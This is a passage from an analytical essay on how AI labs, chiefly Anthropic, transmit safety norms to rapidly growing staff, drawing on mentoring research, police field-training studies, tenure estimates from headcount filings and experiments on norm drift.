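Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge not to continue training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless the company could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Cheddar's *Anthropic Eases A.I. Safety Rules Amid Competition and Pentagon Pressure* describes the new policy as more flexible and nonbinding.

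The company cited competition and a lack of regulation. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME it was "naive" to think the company could have identified bright lines between danger and safety. He also said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (both remarks quoted in Meyer).

If Anthropic found that its tests couldn't show clearly which side of a line a model was on, it had learned something new, and a policy that depended on that line needed to change. The argument about competitors is harder to present as a discovery, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. The company did anticipate the problem, though, and warned in a footnote to the October 2024 version that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

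Critics suggested that the company was moving away from its founding identity. They also noted that the change came in the same week as the confrontation with the Pentagon. Meyer worries about companies reinterpreting their commitments just enough to allow what they were going to do anyway. Around the same time, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team resigned and wrote of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

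An engineer who joined in January and read the old policy in her first week could have drawn either of two lessons by March. She might have concluded that the lab corrects rules it no longer believes in and explains why in public. That would be a good sign for when she has to tell the veterans that their favourite test no longer works. Or she might have concluded that the lab keeps a promise only until doing so becomes difficult, in which case the rule about broken tests may not last either.

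She can't tell from the text alone which lesson is right. She would learn more by finding out whether people below the founders had a real chance to argue about the change, and by watching what the company does the next time caution requires a sacrifice. Leaving the pledge in place and ignoring it would have been worse, because staff would have learned that nobody means what is written in the documents.

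In November 2026, on the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised in a speech that Slashdot excerpts that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This sounds a lot like the old pledge, but it doesn't specify a capability level or how much confidence is enough.

### When authors become guarded

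Unfiltered writing works only if its readers keep it private. For years, Anthropic's staff rarely leaked it. In *Dario's big leak*, Heath (2026) could find only two of Amodei's long messages to employees that had leaked, one from summer 2025 about seeking investors in the Middle East and one from February 2026.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote the February memo on the Friday that OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon, and apparently sent it to all employees over Slack. The Information obtained it by the following Wednesday. In it, he called OpenAI's staff "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*) and harshly criticized President Trump. On Thursday he apologized and said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". Albergotti (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that the memo infuriated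 the administration and encouraged officials to carry out their threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Amodei has told staff that he writes what he really thinks on Slack, but in his apology he said publicly that at least one post didn't reflect his real views. He may simply have written it in anger. If he now writes every post as though a reporter will read it, though, staff will get the corporate language he wanted to spare them. Albergotti hopes Amodei will become more calculating, but wonders whether Anthropic can keep its soul if he does.

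Lawsuits create a similar pressure. Amodei's 2022 memo on the chance of catastrophe came to light through court records, four years after he wrote it for a much smaller company. Written records last, so opposing lawyers can use them as well as new hires. An engineer who posts that half the test questions were broken and the lab nearly shipped anyway is creating evidence, and a cautious lawyer might prefer that she call the launch lead instead. The launch lead would still hear about the bug, but an engineer who later searched Slack for a similar fault would not find her account of it.

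Labs also have safety reasons for secrecy, since some of what they know could help others build dangerous systems. When Amodei worked at OpenAI, he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection, then printed them and handed them to colleagues, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. He also made many of his team's Slack channels private. A printed memo is hard to steal remotely, but a colleague who joins two years later will never come across it. She can't easily learn from people who have left, either. Vendrov chose scenes for his memoir partly because sharing them wouldn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

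### When one author sets the tone

The more one person writes, the more of that person's opinions new hires read alongside the norms. The Washington Post, as excerpted by Slashdot, traces the views that people inside Anthropic treat as obvious to Amodei's output. These include views on China and Claude, and the belief that AI will inevitably supersede humans. The Post also describes a belief that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world. A former employee who left in 2026 described the attitude as putting on capes to be the responsible ones, so that acquiring more power becomes the responsible thing to do.

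An investor quoted in The Information's profile called Amodei more of a religious leader than a chief executive. His interests also shape what people work on. He had the company's economists model how the "singularity", a point at which AI progress becomes explosive, would affect American output and unemployment.

These beliefs can change how staff apply safety norms, though none of them is a safety norm itself. If powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, a delay at a careful lab mainly helps a careless one get ahead. Kaplan's argument about competitors and the launch lead's reply about Thursday both depend on something like this. An engineer who thinks governments could still slow the whole industry would weigh the delay differently. But to say so, she would have to dispute a view her colleagues have been reading from the same author for years, and many people would keep quiet.

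People at Anthropic describe a much more argumentative workplace. Avasare said that the company encourages staff to challenge its leaders publicly. After one all-hands meeting, an employee wrote in Amodei's notebook channel that they didn't appreciate how he had put something, which started a big debate. Amodei told Patel that everyone is "debating and discussing how best to accomplish the mission". According to 凤凰网, some staff also joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", a reference to Altman's nickname. Staff who were afraid of him probably wouldn't make that joke often enough for a journalist to hear it.

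This is decent evidence that staff can object to what Amodei says, but weaker evidence that they change his mind. Avasare's example was about how Amodei had expressed something, and the debate Amodei described takes the mission for granted. Anthropic could find out by going through a few years of his archived posts, counting how often he changed a decision after a reply, and checking whether the people who wrote those replies still work there.

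## Mentoring and learning from veterans

The engineer can read in the Slack archive that a launch lead once thanked a colleague for finding a faulty test. The archive doesn't record whether that colleague was promoted the next spring, or whether the launch lead avoided working with them from then on, but she can find out by working near people who were there at the time.

Fradera (2012), in *When and how does mentoring matter?*, describes a mentor as a more experienced person who acts as a role model, offers guidance and provides a safe space for learning. According to *Exploring mentorship as a strategy to build capacity for knowledge translation research*, the researcher Kram found that mentors give professional support, which includes coaching, sponsorship and protection, and psychosocial support, which includes role modelling, counselling and friendship. Protection may matter most for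 safety norms, because if an engineer speaks up and a launch lead complains about her, a respected mentor can say that she was right to do so.

Other colleagues help her in different ways. A buddy, such as the one Anthropic's onboarding manager arranges for each new hire, can tell her where the logs are. Her manager decides what she works on and presumably has a say in her review, so she has a reason to hide her doubts from him. She may also pick up how an experienced colleague reads a log by sitting beside him, even though he has no duty to teach her. One person can do all of these things, but assigning every new hire a buddy doesn't guarantee that any of them has a mentor.

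### What newcomers learn by watching

Suppose that in the engineer's second week, a veteran on her team notices that a safety test ran with the wrong settings. He reruns ten questions by hand to make sure, then writes to the launch lead and copies the engineer. The launch lead asks how long a full rerun would take and moves the launch to Monday. At lunch the next day, nobody seems annoyed about the delay, and a few months later the veteran gets the project he wanted.

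The new hire has now seen which warnings people act on, how much evidence they expect and how a delay affects someone's career. An induction talk could hardly have convinced her that the company doesn't punish people for delays, because a company that did would give the same talk.

She would learn just as quickly from a bad example. If the veteran sees the wrong settings, says that this test is always a bit off and goes back to his work, she learns that some error is acceptable.

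Newcomers can also learn things that nobody meant to teach them. In *Pick Your FTOs Carefully*, Johnson (2018) imagines a police trainer who deals properly with a difficult man, then tells his rookie that he would have roughed the man up if he hadn't been wearing a body camera. The trainer may only be venting, but the rookie may conclude that force is acceptable when an officer can get away with it. A veteran at an AI lab who reports that a test was run with the wrong settings, then grumbles that the test is a waste of time, also risks teaching the wrong lesson.

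The main drawback of learning this way is that it depends on what happens to come up. If nobody delays a launch in the engineer's first three months, she can't learn from watching it happen.

### Mentors before the first day

Some people get a mentor from a lab before they work at one. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outsiders to spend several months on a research project with Anthropic mentors. OpenAI's residency is a paid route into AI research for people from other fields. MATS, an independent programme, matches aspiring AI safety researchers with established ones, some of whom work at the labs.

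These programmes both select and socialize fellows. A mentor can watch a fellow work for months, while a culture interviewer has about 45 minutes. Suppose that three weeks before the programme ends, a fellow discovers that a bug explains the exciting result in her draft paper. If she tells her mentor, she may finish without a paper. Her decision would be far better evidence of her character than her answer to an interview question about worthless shares. But if she keeps quiet, her mentor may never learn about the bug.

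She also learns from how her mentor reacts to the news. If he helps her write up the failure, she will probably remember it when she finds a broken test somewhere else. But she may want a job, and his opinion could decide whether she gets one, so she has much the same reason to please him as a candidate has to please an interviewer.

The share of fellows a lab later hires is weak evidence that mentoring changed them. If a lab hires 30 of every 100 fellows, it may have picked the 30 who already had its habits. To measure what mentoring added, the lab could compare those 30 with people who narrowly missed a fellowship place and joined the lab some other way. Even then, a fellow who spends the whole fellowship on a research paper may never have seen colleagues argue about a launch date.

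### What mentoring changes on average

*Does Mentoring Matter?* (Eby, Allen and colleagues, 2008) compared people who had been mentored with people who hadn't, using 116 samples with 45,705 people in total. The effects were generally small, though larger for workplace and academic mentoring than for youth mentoring. In slides about the work, Eby counts an effect of .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large.

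If half of a company's staff have mentors and the effect on performance is .10, about 54 of every 100 people with mentors would be in the top half of performers, compared with 46 of every 100 without. That difference is worth having if mentoring takes few resources, but it is too small to base a safety culture on. *Career benefits associated with mentoring for protégés* (2004) likewise reports small effects on objective outcomes such as pay.

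But a small average can hide large effects in opposite directions. If half of a lab's mentors taught newcomers to report every fault and half taught them to overlook faults, the average effect on reporting would be about zero, even though every mentor had an effect. These reviews also measured things like pay and job satisfaction, which are weak evidence of whether a mentor taught someone to delay a launch.

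Labs can assign mentors or let people find their own. *Exploring mentorship* links both kinds of mentoring to benefits including more promotions, less stress and a lower chance of leaving. Comparing the two fairly is hard because a veteran who chooses whom to help will often choose someone who would have done well anyway. Even so, informal mentoring doesn't seem to have large effects, at least for young people. *Does Natural Mentoring Matter?* pooled 24 studies, with 63,327 participants, of young people who had found a mentor in their everyday lives, and the average correlation with good outcomes was .106.

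The best argument for assigning mentors to pass on safety norms is that every new hire gets one. Without assignments, veterans may favor newcomers who read the same blogs as they do, and a hospital pharmacist who joined from outside the field could be left without a mentor.

### What police recruits learn from their trainers

The best evidence that newcomers pick up veterans' habits comes from police departments, which keep records of use of force and complaints. In the United States, new officers spend months after the academy on patrol with a field training officer, who both teaches and evaluates them.

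These trainers can undo what the academy taught. Johnson describes a study by the criminologist Allison Chappell of a city department trying to introduce community policing. The department changed its policies, gave existing officers a short course and taught recruits the new approach at length in the academy. But the field trainers didn't practise it, and their message to rookies was "we don't do that crap." *Socialization of police violence*, a thesis based on fieldwork in three departments, also describes trainers whose messages often differed sharply from official policy and from what leaders wanted.

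Getty, Worrall and Morris (2016), in *How far from the tree does the apple fall?*, tried to measure how much the trainer matters by following 218 new officers in one large department through their first two years. Each recruit had ridden with at least three trainers, so the researchers used a statistical model that could handle several trainers per recruit. In that model, differences between trainers accounted for about a quarter of the variation between recruits in later misconduct allegations. This doesn't mean that trainers caused a quarter of the misconduct.

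Johnson writes that a couple of trainers had recruits who were more likely to draw complaints, and that the odds rose the more often a recruit rode with them. Nobody knows what those trainers did differently. The department selected its trainers strictly and could remove any who received a substantiated complaint, so those trainers probably weren't committing serious misconduct in front of recruits. They may have shown contempt for the rules, or been too tired or timid to correct recruits.

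The Marshall Project's *One Roadblock to Police Reform* (2020) reports Getty's finding that recruits who drew complaints were likely to have had trainers with allegations against them too. But Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023), in *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, point out that Getty didn't examine whether complaints against trainers caused the complaints against their recruits.

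Adger and colleagues could better test cause and effect because they studied the Dallas police from 2013 to 2019, when the department assigned recruits to trainers without considering the recruits' characteristics or academy performance. Otherwise, aggressive recruits might have ended up with aggressive trainers by choice. The researchers calculated how often each trainer had used force before the recruit arrived, compared with other officers at similar calls.

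Recruits whose first trainer was one standard deviation more forceful, which meant using force 138% more often, later used force 12% more often themselves. They took on roughly a tenth of the difference between trainers. This effect was modest, but it lasted for at least two and a half years after training, although recruits had spent only about ten weeks with that trainer. Classroom courses on treating the public fairly, by contrast, had large effects that soon faded.

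The researchers also ruled out simpler explanations. The recruits weren't policing more actively in general, and the result didn't depend on whether they had seen the trainer use force or later rode with the same trainer again. The study has since appeared in the *American Economic Review*, and Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers* reports the increase in the published version as 14% to 18%, almost all of it due to the first trainer.

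It is probably sensible for a lab to put its best people with newcomers in the first weeks. In Dallas, though, the first trainer also came back at the end to evaluate the recruit, so first impressions may not be the whole explanation. Recruits may have paid most attention to the person who would decide whether they passed.

Good habits also seem to spread. According to the National Policing Institute, Indianapolis recruits whose trainers had fewer recorded force incidents took longer to use force for the first time.

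### Learning from peers and managers

New hires also spend much of their time with people who aren't their mentors. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes a study by Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart of the records of about 35,000 people in London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. The researchers looked at what happened to officers' conduct when a new colleague joined their group. A 10% rise in the share of an officer's peers with a history of misconduct raised that officer's own chance of misconduct by nearly 8% over the next three months. The chance fell again when such peers left.

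*Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (Simpson and Kirk, 2022) found no such effect in Dallas. The study used more than a million emergency calls to work out which of 3,475 officers had worked together on which days in 2013 and 2014. Officers who had answered calls alongside colleagues with a disciplinary record were no more likely to get into trouble.

The studies measured different things. Simpson and Kirk counted only misconduct that led to discipline, so they would have missed bad habits that nobody punished. The officers they studied also met at the scene of a call, perhaps for an hour, whereas the London study linked officers who shared a line manager. People may learn little from a brief encounter and much more from months in the same group. If so, a lab can't expect new hires to learn much from meeting a veteran over coffee.

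Frake and Harmon (2023), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct*, found that recruits learn from one another too. Chicago's police department assigned applicants to training cohorts by lottery. Among 11,121 officers, those whose classmates drew one standard deviation more complaints during training received about 5% more complaints themselves, averaged over the rest of their careers. Frake and Harmon think classmates were responsible, because cohorts in the same year had largely the same instructors and field trainers. The academy's teaching left it unclear what counted as proper conduct, so recruits looked to each other.

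Some of these officers later became supervisors. Officers under a supervisor with a worse record (again by one standard deviation) received about 8% more complaints that year. Most of the increase came before the supervisor submitted the annual review, when complaints were about 12% higher. Afterwards they were only 3% or 4% higher, which could be chance. The effect also weakened once officers moved to another supervisor.

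Officers may therefore have been adapting to the person about to grade them. An engineer might report every fault while she is reviewed by a manager who likes fault reports, then stop under a manager who doesn't. A mentor who didn't review her would have less power over her, but what she learned from him might last longer.

These results apply to labs only loosely. Police officers use force often enough for researchers to count, while an AI lab may delay only a few launches a year. Complaints are also an imperfect sign of misconduct, and an engineer who ignores a bug will rarely receive one. A lab can't apply the percentages to its own staff, but the police studies are still a good reason to care who its mentors are, even if the average benefit of having one is small.

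### Choosing the veterans

Police departments have often chosen trainers badly. The Marshall Project reviewed ten big-city departments and found that it was not uncommon for trainers to have histories of misconduct and complaints. Officers saw the job as a mark of prestige and seniority. Federal officials trying to reform the Albuquerque police told the department to lower the experience it required of trainers from four years to three, because some older officers were hostile to the changes.

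In Grand Prairie, near Dallas, officers who apply to become trainers have to explain to a panel of trainers and supervisors why they want the job. Those selected get 120 hours of instruction. The lieutenant who ran the programme said that a very successful officer is not always a very successful trainer.

Someone who joined an AI lab in 2021 is not necessarily a good mentor, though the lab has a similar temptation to assume so. A veteran may remember the founders' arguments about safety perfectly and still be curt with anyone who brings him a false alarm. Before assigning him a newcomer, the lab could ask the last few people he worked with what happened when they told him something was wrong.

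Veterans can also pass on a bad norm without anyone doing something they would recognize as misconduct. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster. Before the accident, engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Because the shuttles kept coming back safely, the engineers came to accept some damage as normal, and then a little more. Similarly, a team at an AI lab might launch a model after a bug left out 2% of the test questions, and see no harm result. A year later, it might accept 10%. When a new engineer finds half the questions missing, a veteran may sincerely tell her that this test always loses a few. She may be the only person on the team who finds this strange, and she will stop noticing such problems if she adopts his sense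 of what is normal.

### Asking a model instead of a colleague

New hires at AI labs can now ask a model many of their questions, as Boyle described at OpenAI. If they ask colleagues less as a result, they have fewer chances to see how veterans think.

AI tools may have reduced contact between colleagues at Anthropic. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code and Cowork, said on a podcast that work on the Claude Code team "could start being a lonely experience" because everyone was working with their agents so much. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reports that the company responded with hackathons and with pair-programming lunches, where employees show one another how they use Claude Code. Fung considered both successful and said she learns something every time she watches someone work.

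A company spokesperson told Rogelberg that pairing used to be about working through a tough problem together but is now increasingly about seeing how a colleague uses the new tools. When two people are stuck on a problem, the newcomer sees when her senior colleague gets suspicious and which issues he insists on resolving. She may see much less of that when he demonstrates how he uses his agents.

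Fung was giving her impression of one team. She didn't say how often its new members used to ask veterans for help or do now, and she wasn't talking about safety. There is reasonably good evidence of the loneliness, but any effect on safety norms is conjecture.

This could help in some ways. A new hire may be too embarrassed to ask a veteran what a refusal score is, but she can ask Claude at any hour, as often as she likes. If she describes the truncated questions, Claude may well tell her that the result is invalid and that she should report it, which is better advice than she would get from a colleague who has stopped noticing such problems. Veterans who no longer have to explain where the logs are may also have more time for harder questions.

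She could also lose, without noticing, the chance for her questions to alert colleagues to a problem. If six newcomers each ask a different veteran about the same odd line in a log, the veterans may mention it to one another and realize that something is broken. If all six ask a model instead, each may get a sensible explanation and nobody may see the pattern, unless the lab looks for it in their conversations with the model.

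Asking a model instead of a colleague may also leave her with fewer allies. If the launch lead gets angry with her, she will need someone who knows her work and is willing to defend it. People usually become willing to do that after months of small conversations, many of which begin with a question a model could have answered.

A lab could check some of this with its existing records by counting how many questions new hires ask colleagues on Slack in their first three months and how that number has changed since 2023. It could then randomly assign some teams to regular pairing with a veteran, plant truncated tests in the ordinary work of all teams, and compare how often newcomers on paired and unpaired teams report them.

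What an engineer learns from a veteran would depend on what the pair works on. An hour on managing several agents at once would probably make her faster. If the veteran instead brought the logs of last week's safety test, she could see which lines made him stop and whom he wrote to about them.

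## Whether the methods hold up at thousands of hires

A new engineer would learn a lot from an hour of reading test logs with a veteran, but a lab can't hire more people who remember its early years. As the lab grows, each veteran has more newcomers to teach, and the newcomers have to start teaching one another sooner.

### From forty people to 5,300

Vendrov remembers about forty people in Anthropic's office in the autumn of 2022. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counts 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year. The best figures for later years are in the company's registration filing, which it has strong legal reasons to get right. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing gives roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, seven weeks before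 the shares began trading.

Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. Contrary Research quotes him as saying, "Talent density beats talent mass." The company then added about 4,400 people in 21 months.

Press counts lagged well behind the filing. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, gave that figure in February 2026, and Fortune gave 2,500 in June. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, still gave 3,500 in October, although the filing gives 5,300 for an earlier date. The filing is a much safer basis for working out how new the staff are.

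OpenAI started from a larger base. Pasricha reports that it had 375 people in February 2023 and 770 later that year, and Calvin French-Owen saw it grow from 1,000 to 3,000 during his year or so there. The data company Zeki estimates that the number of researchers and engineers has grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

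### How long half the staff have been there

Headcounts are enough to estimate tenure, the time a current employee has been with the organization. Suppose a company hires at a constant rate of h new people a year for each existing employee, and nobody leaves. In t years its headcount grows by a factor of e^(ht). The people who have been there for more than t years are the ones who were there t years ago, so they make up e^(−ht) of today's staff. Median tenure is the t that makes this share one half, which is ln 2 / h. With no departures, it is also the time the company takes to double its headcount.

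The formula for the share still works if people leave, as long as newcomers and veterans leave at the same rate, q. The company then grows at h − q, so t years ago it had e^(−(h−q)t) of today's headcount, and e^(−qt) of those people are still there. Multiplying the two gives e^(−ht) again. Headcount now doubles in ln 2 / (h − q) years, which is longer than the median tenure.

If OpenAI grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 while French-Owen worked there, he should have been in the top third by tenure when he left, or slightly higher once some of the original thousand had gone. He put himself in the top 30%, which is consistent with those figures.

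Anthropic's headcount grew 5.64 times in the 1.75 years between the two dates in its filing. The natural logarithm of 5.64 is 1.73, so h is 1.73 / 1.75, or about 0.99, and median tenure is 0.70 years. Two other sources allow the same calculation. The first is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce. The company tripled in size in a year, according to a Chinese account of the study, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). The second is Zeki's growth rate for researchers and engineers.

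| Basis | Growth | Median tenure if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Registration filing, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 5.6 times in 21 months | 8.4 months |
| Anthropic's workforce study, year to October 2026 | 3 times in a year | 7.6 months |
| Zeki, researchers and engineers since 2022 | 2.5 times a year | 9.0 months |

Departures hardly change this. Zeki counted 22 hires for every departure among Anthropic's researchers and engineers in 2025. If that ratio held for all staff, the filing's figure would fall from 8.4 months to 8.0.

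EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports a similar figure from the investor Paul Kedrosky, who estimated median tenure at roughly nine months based on the company's age and growth. The company did not disclose this number, but a simple calculation from the filing would give a similar result.

The same method gives about ten months for researchers and engineers at OpenAI, where Zeki counted 5.7 hires per departure. At DeepMind it gives between 17 and 32 months. The range is wide because DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 hires per departure in 2023 to about 2 in 2026.

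An engineer who joins a company growing as fast as Anthropic gains seniority quickly. After six months she has been there longer than 39% of her colleagues, and after a year longer than 63%. A newcomer who asks her how things are done will reasonably assume she is experienced, although she may have seen only one or two arguments about a delayed launch.

### Who is left to teach

The number of veterans is also limited to the forty from 2022, and some of them, including Vendrov, have left.

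| Already there in | Headcount then | Largest possible share of staff in September 2026 | Later arrivals for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | about 40 | 0.8% | 132 |
| January 2023 | 85 | 1.6% | 61 |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | 5.7% | 17 |
| December 2024 | 940 | 18% | 4.6 |

If Anthropic had spread these people at random over teams of eight, about one team in five would have nobody hired before 2025, and more than three in five would have nobody hired before 2024. Veterans probably cluster in research and management, which would leave even fewer for the sales and finance teams.

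That matters because new hires at the labs increasingly join such teams. SignalFire (2026), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, found that the frontier labs employ proportionally more people in recruiting, finance and law than the big technology companies do. In sales, marketing and design, the proportions are now similar. These colleagues help to set the norm, as does the salesperson who complains about a delayed launch.

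A lab can grow quickly without leaving all the screening to recent arrivals. If Anthropic holds five culture interviews for each person it hires, the roughly 3,500 people it hired in the year to September 2026 would have required 17,500 interviews. The 940 employees who joined in 2024 or earlier could have covered these with about 19 interviews each, or 14 hours of their year. The company could easily spare that time. If it accepts interviewers with 30 days' tenure, as Meyer reports, the reason is unlikely to be a shortage of people who have been there longer.

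But if every new hire spent an hour a day for three months learning beside one of those 940 people, each veteran would have to give up about five hours a week all year, including the founders, the lawyers and the people who are bad at explaining things. So colleagues who arrived only a few months earlier will do most of the daily teaching.

These colleagues learned from others in turn. Suppose each newcomer learns the norms from one colleague, chosen at random from those already there. If the company has grown from 40 people to 5,300, the average employee is then ln(5,300 / 40), or about 4.9, steps from one of the original 40. Real newcomers learn from several people and can read what the founders wrote, but much of what they know about how colleagues react will still have passed through a series of people like this.

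### A norm passed down a chain

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been in the company's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). People copy one another much less accurately than cells copy DNA, and psychologists have measured the loss of accuracy in the laboratory.

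Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell reported the classic experiment in 1961, in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*. They asked small groups of people in a dark room to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but it seems to drift in the dark, and people judging alone usually said it moved about 4 inches. When newcomers were grouped with accomplices who said 15 or 16 inches, their estimates rose sharply. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced one member after every 30 judgements, starting with the accomplices, until the group contained only real participants who had learned from others.

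The inflated estimates persisted for four or five rounds of replacement after the last accomplice had left. Participants who had never met an accomplice passed the error on in good faith to others who hadn't either. But the estimates gradually shrank back to what people said when they were alone, because each newcomer compromised a little between what the others said and what she saw.

A norm about safety tests isn't arbitrary in the way that 15 inches was. In *Norm Change Over Subject Generations as a Function of Arbitrariness of Prescribed Norms* (1976), M. K. MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif used the same light but varied how arbitrary the norm was by changing how far the accomplices' estimates were from what people saw for themselves. They found that the more arbitrary norm faded faster.

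Even when the argument for a safety norm is excellent, a new hire's own experience may point the other way, because most of the faults that delay a launch will turn out to have been harmless. If she has watched three launches slip in her first four months over faults that caused no harm, the norm will look rather arbitrary to her. She will probably still follow it while her colleagues do, and then teach a slightly weaker version to whoever arrives next.

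A lab can make the norm less arbitrary by showing people the evidence behind it. If a team repairs a truncated test and the model then fails, everyone who complained about the delay should see the new score. If the model passes, the team can explain how likely a failure was, given what they knew at the time.

The darkroom groups had two to four members, with nothing at stake in their answers, no written records and no leader reminding them of the right number every two weeks. A lab has stakes, records and such a leader, so the experiments don't show that its norms will last exactly five steps. They are better evidence about the direction of the drift, which was towards whatever people would have thought without the group. At a lab where most newcomers come from ordinary technology companies, norms would presumably drift towards the view that a launch date is a promise to customers and a formatting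 bug can wait.

### Adding people slowly

The economist Roberto Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) is more encouraging. His participants played a weak-link game, in which everyone secretly picks a number from 1 to 7 and everyone's pay depends on the lowest number picked. In a common version, a player gets 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times her own number. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and 70 cents if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only 10 cents.

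Everybody would like the whole group to pick 7, but each player will do so only if she trusts every other player to do the same. Checking a model before a launch is similar in some ways. If one team doesn't test its part thoroughly, the launch can go wrong even though ten others did. A team that expects this to happen may see less reason to put in extra work itself.

Pairs of players usually pick high numbers, but groups that start large never do. Weber's groups of twelve fell to low numbers, as in earlier research. He then started with pairs and gradually added people until there were twelve. Some of these groups kept picking high numbers at full size when the entrants knew how the group had played in earlier rounds, but the groups fell to low numbers when entrants didn't know that history.

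On Weber's account, a lab can therefore work on its hiring pace and on what it shows newcomers. Anthropic's pace is less alarming than it sounds, because the company adds only about 4% to its staff every two weeks. Adding one person to a group of eleven is a bigger jump. It probably matters more how often newcomers see the norm applied before they have to show it to somebody else. Olson writes that Anthropic launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. At that rate, staff would see about 250 launches in the time it takes the company to double. Most would involve no dispute about safety, but staff would still have plenty of chances to see one.

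A lab can show new hires its history more easily than it can slow its growth. It could give the engineer a list of the last twenty launches on her first day, showing what problems people reported, who reported them, whether the launch date changed and whether the problems turned out to be real. The list would work only if it were complete. Weber's entrants learned what the group had actually done, but a lab would be tempted to leave out the launches that went ahead despite a warning.

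The comparison has limits. Weber's players couldn't talk, and they all wanted the same outcome, whereas a head of sales and a test engineer may want different things even when they trust each other completely. One selfish or confused player was also enough to ruin a group. Labs can overlap their checks so that a second team catches what the first missed, so the game may exaggerate how fragile a lab is.

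### A simulated company

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll simulated a company in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). Each employee had a score for how far she had taken on the culture that management wanted. New hires started with higher scores if the company was choosier. Managers and co-workers then pulled employees' scores up or down, with recent hires affected most. Employees who fitted badly were more likely to leave. Harrison and Carroll varied growth, turnover, selectivity and the strength of socialization to imitate several kinds of organization, including a fast-growing entrepreneurial firm.

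The average score usually settled at a stable level, even as people came and went. Fast growth and high turnover didn't necessarily weaken the culture, because both brought in people who were easy to teach, and turnover also removed some who had never fitted in.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a culture can settle in this way. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 950 hold a safety norm, and it doubles in size. Its applicants have changed since it became famous, so only 320 of the 1,000 new hires arrive with the norm. Each of the other 680 works beside one established colleague picked at random. If that colleague holds the norm, the new hire adopts it 80% of the time. About 517 do, so 1,787 of the lab's 2,000 employees, or 89%, now hold the norm. At the same rates, the share falls to 85% after a second doubling and 82% after a third.

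The share keeps falling towards 70% but never drops below it, because at 70% each new class ends up with the same share as the staff it joined. The time each doubling takes doesn't affect this, so the lab would reach 82% after three doublings whether they took two years or twenty.

The final share of staff who hold the norm depends on how well the lab screens and teaches. If veterans became so busy that newcomers picked up the norm only 50% of the time, the share would sink towards 48%. If teaching stayed that weak but the lab screened well enough that 80% of newcomers arrived with the norm, the share would settle at 89%. In this calculation, fast growth is harmful only if it makes screening or teaching worse.

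Heavy use of AI agents could easily make the teaching worse at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck there. By August 2026, the AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Veterans with that much to read may well tell newcomers to ask Claude instead of answering their questions themselves.

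Anthropic's new hires also aren't the blank slates who learned fastest in the simulation. 腾讯科技 reports that junior people made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and only 9% in 2026. Someone with ten years at another company has learned its norms, and may think it inconsiderate to raise problems two days before a launch. But she has probably also sent unwelcome messages before without lasting harm. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, which should help if it means that new hires report faults without waiting for permission.

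Harrison and Carroll's score also measured agreement with what management wanted. Nobody in the simulation had to tell the managers they were wrong. A lab could score well on that measure even if its staff all agreed to leave a bug until after the launch because the launch lead said it could wait.

### What staff retention shows

Anthropic's unusually high staff retention may help it preserve its norms. SignalFire (2025) put retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that the figure is the share of employees, hired at least two years earlier, who were still there at the end of their second year.

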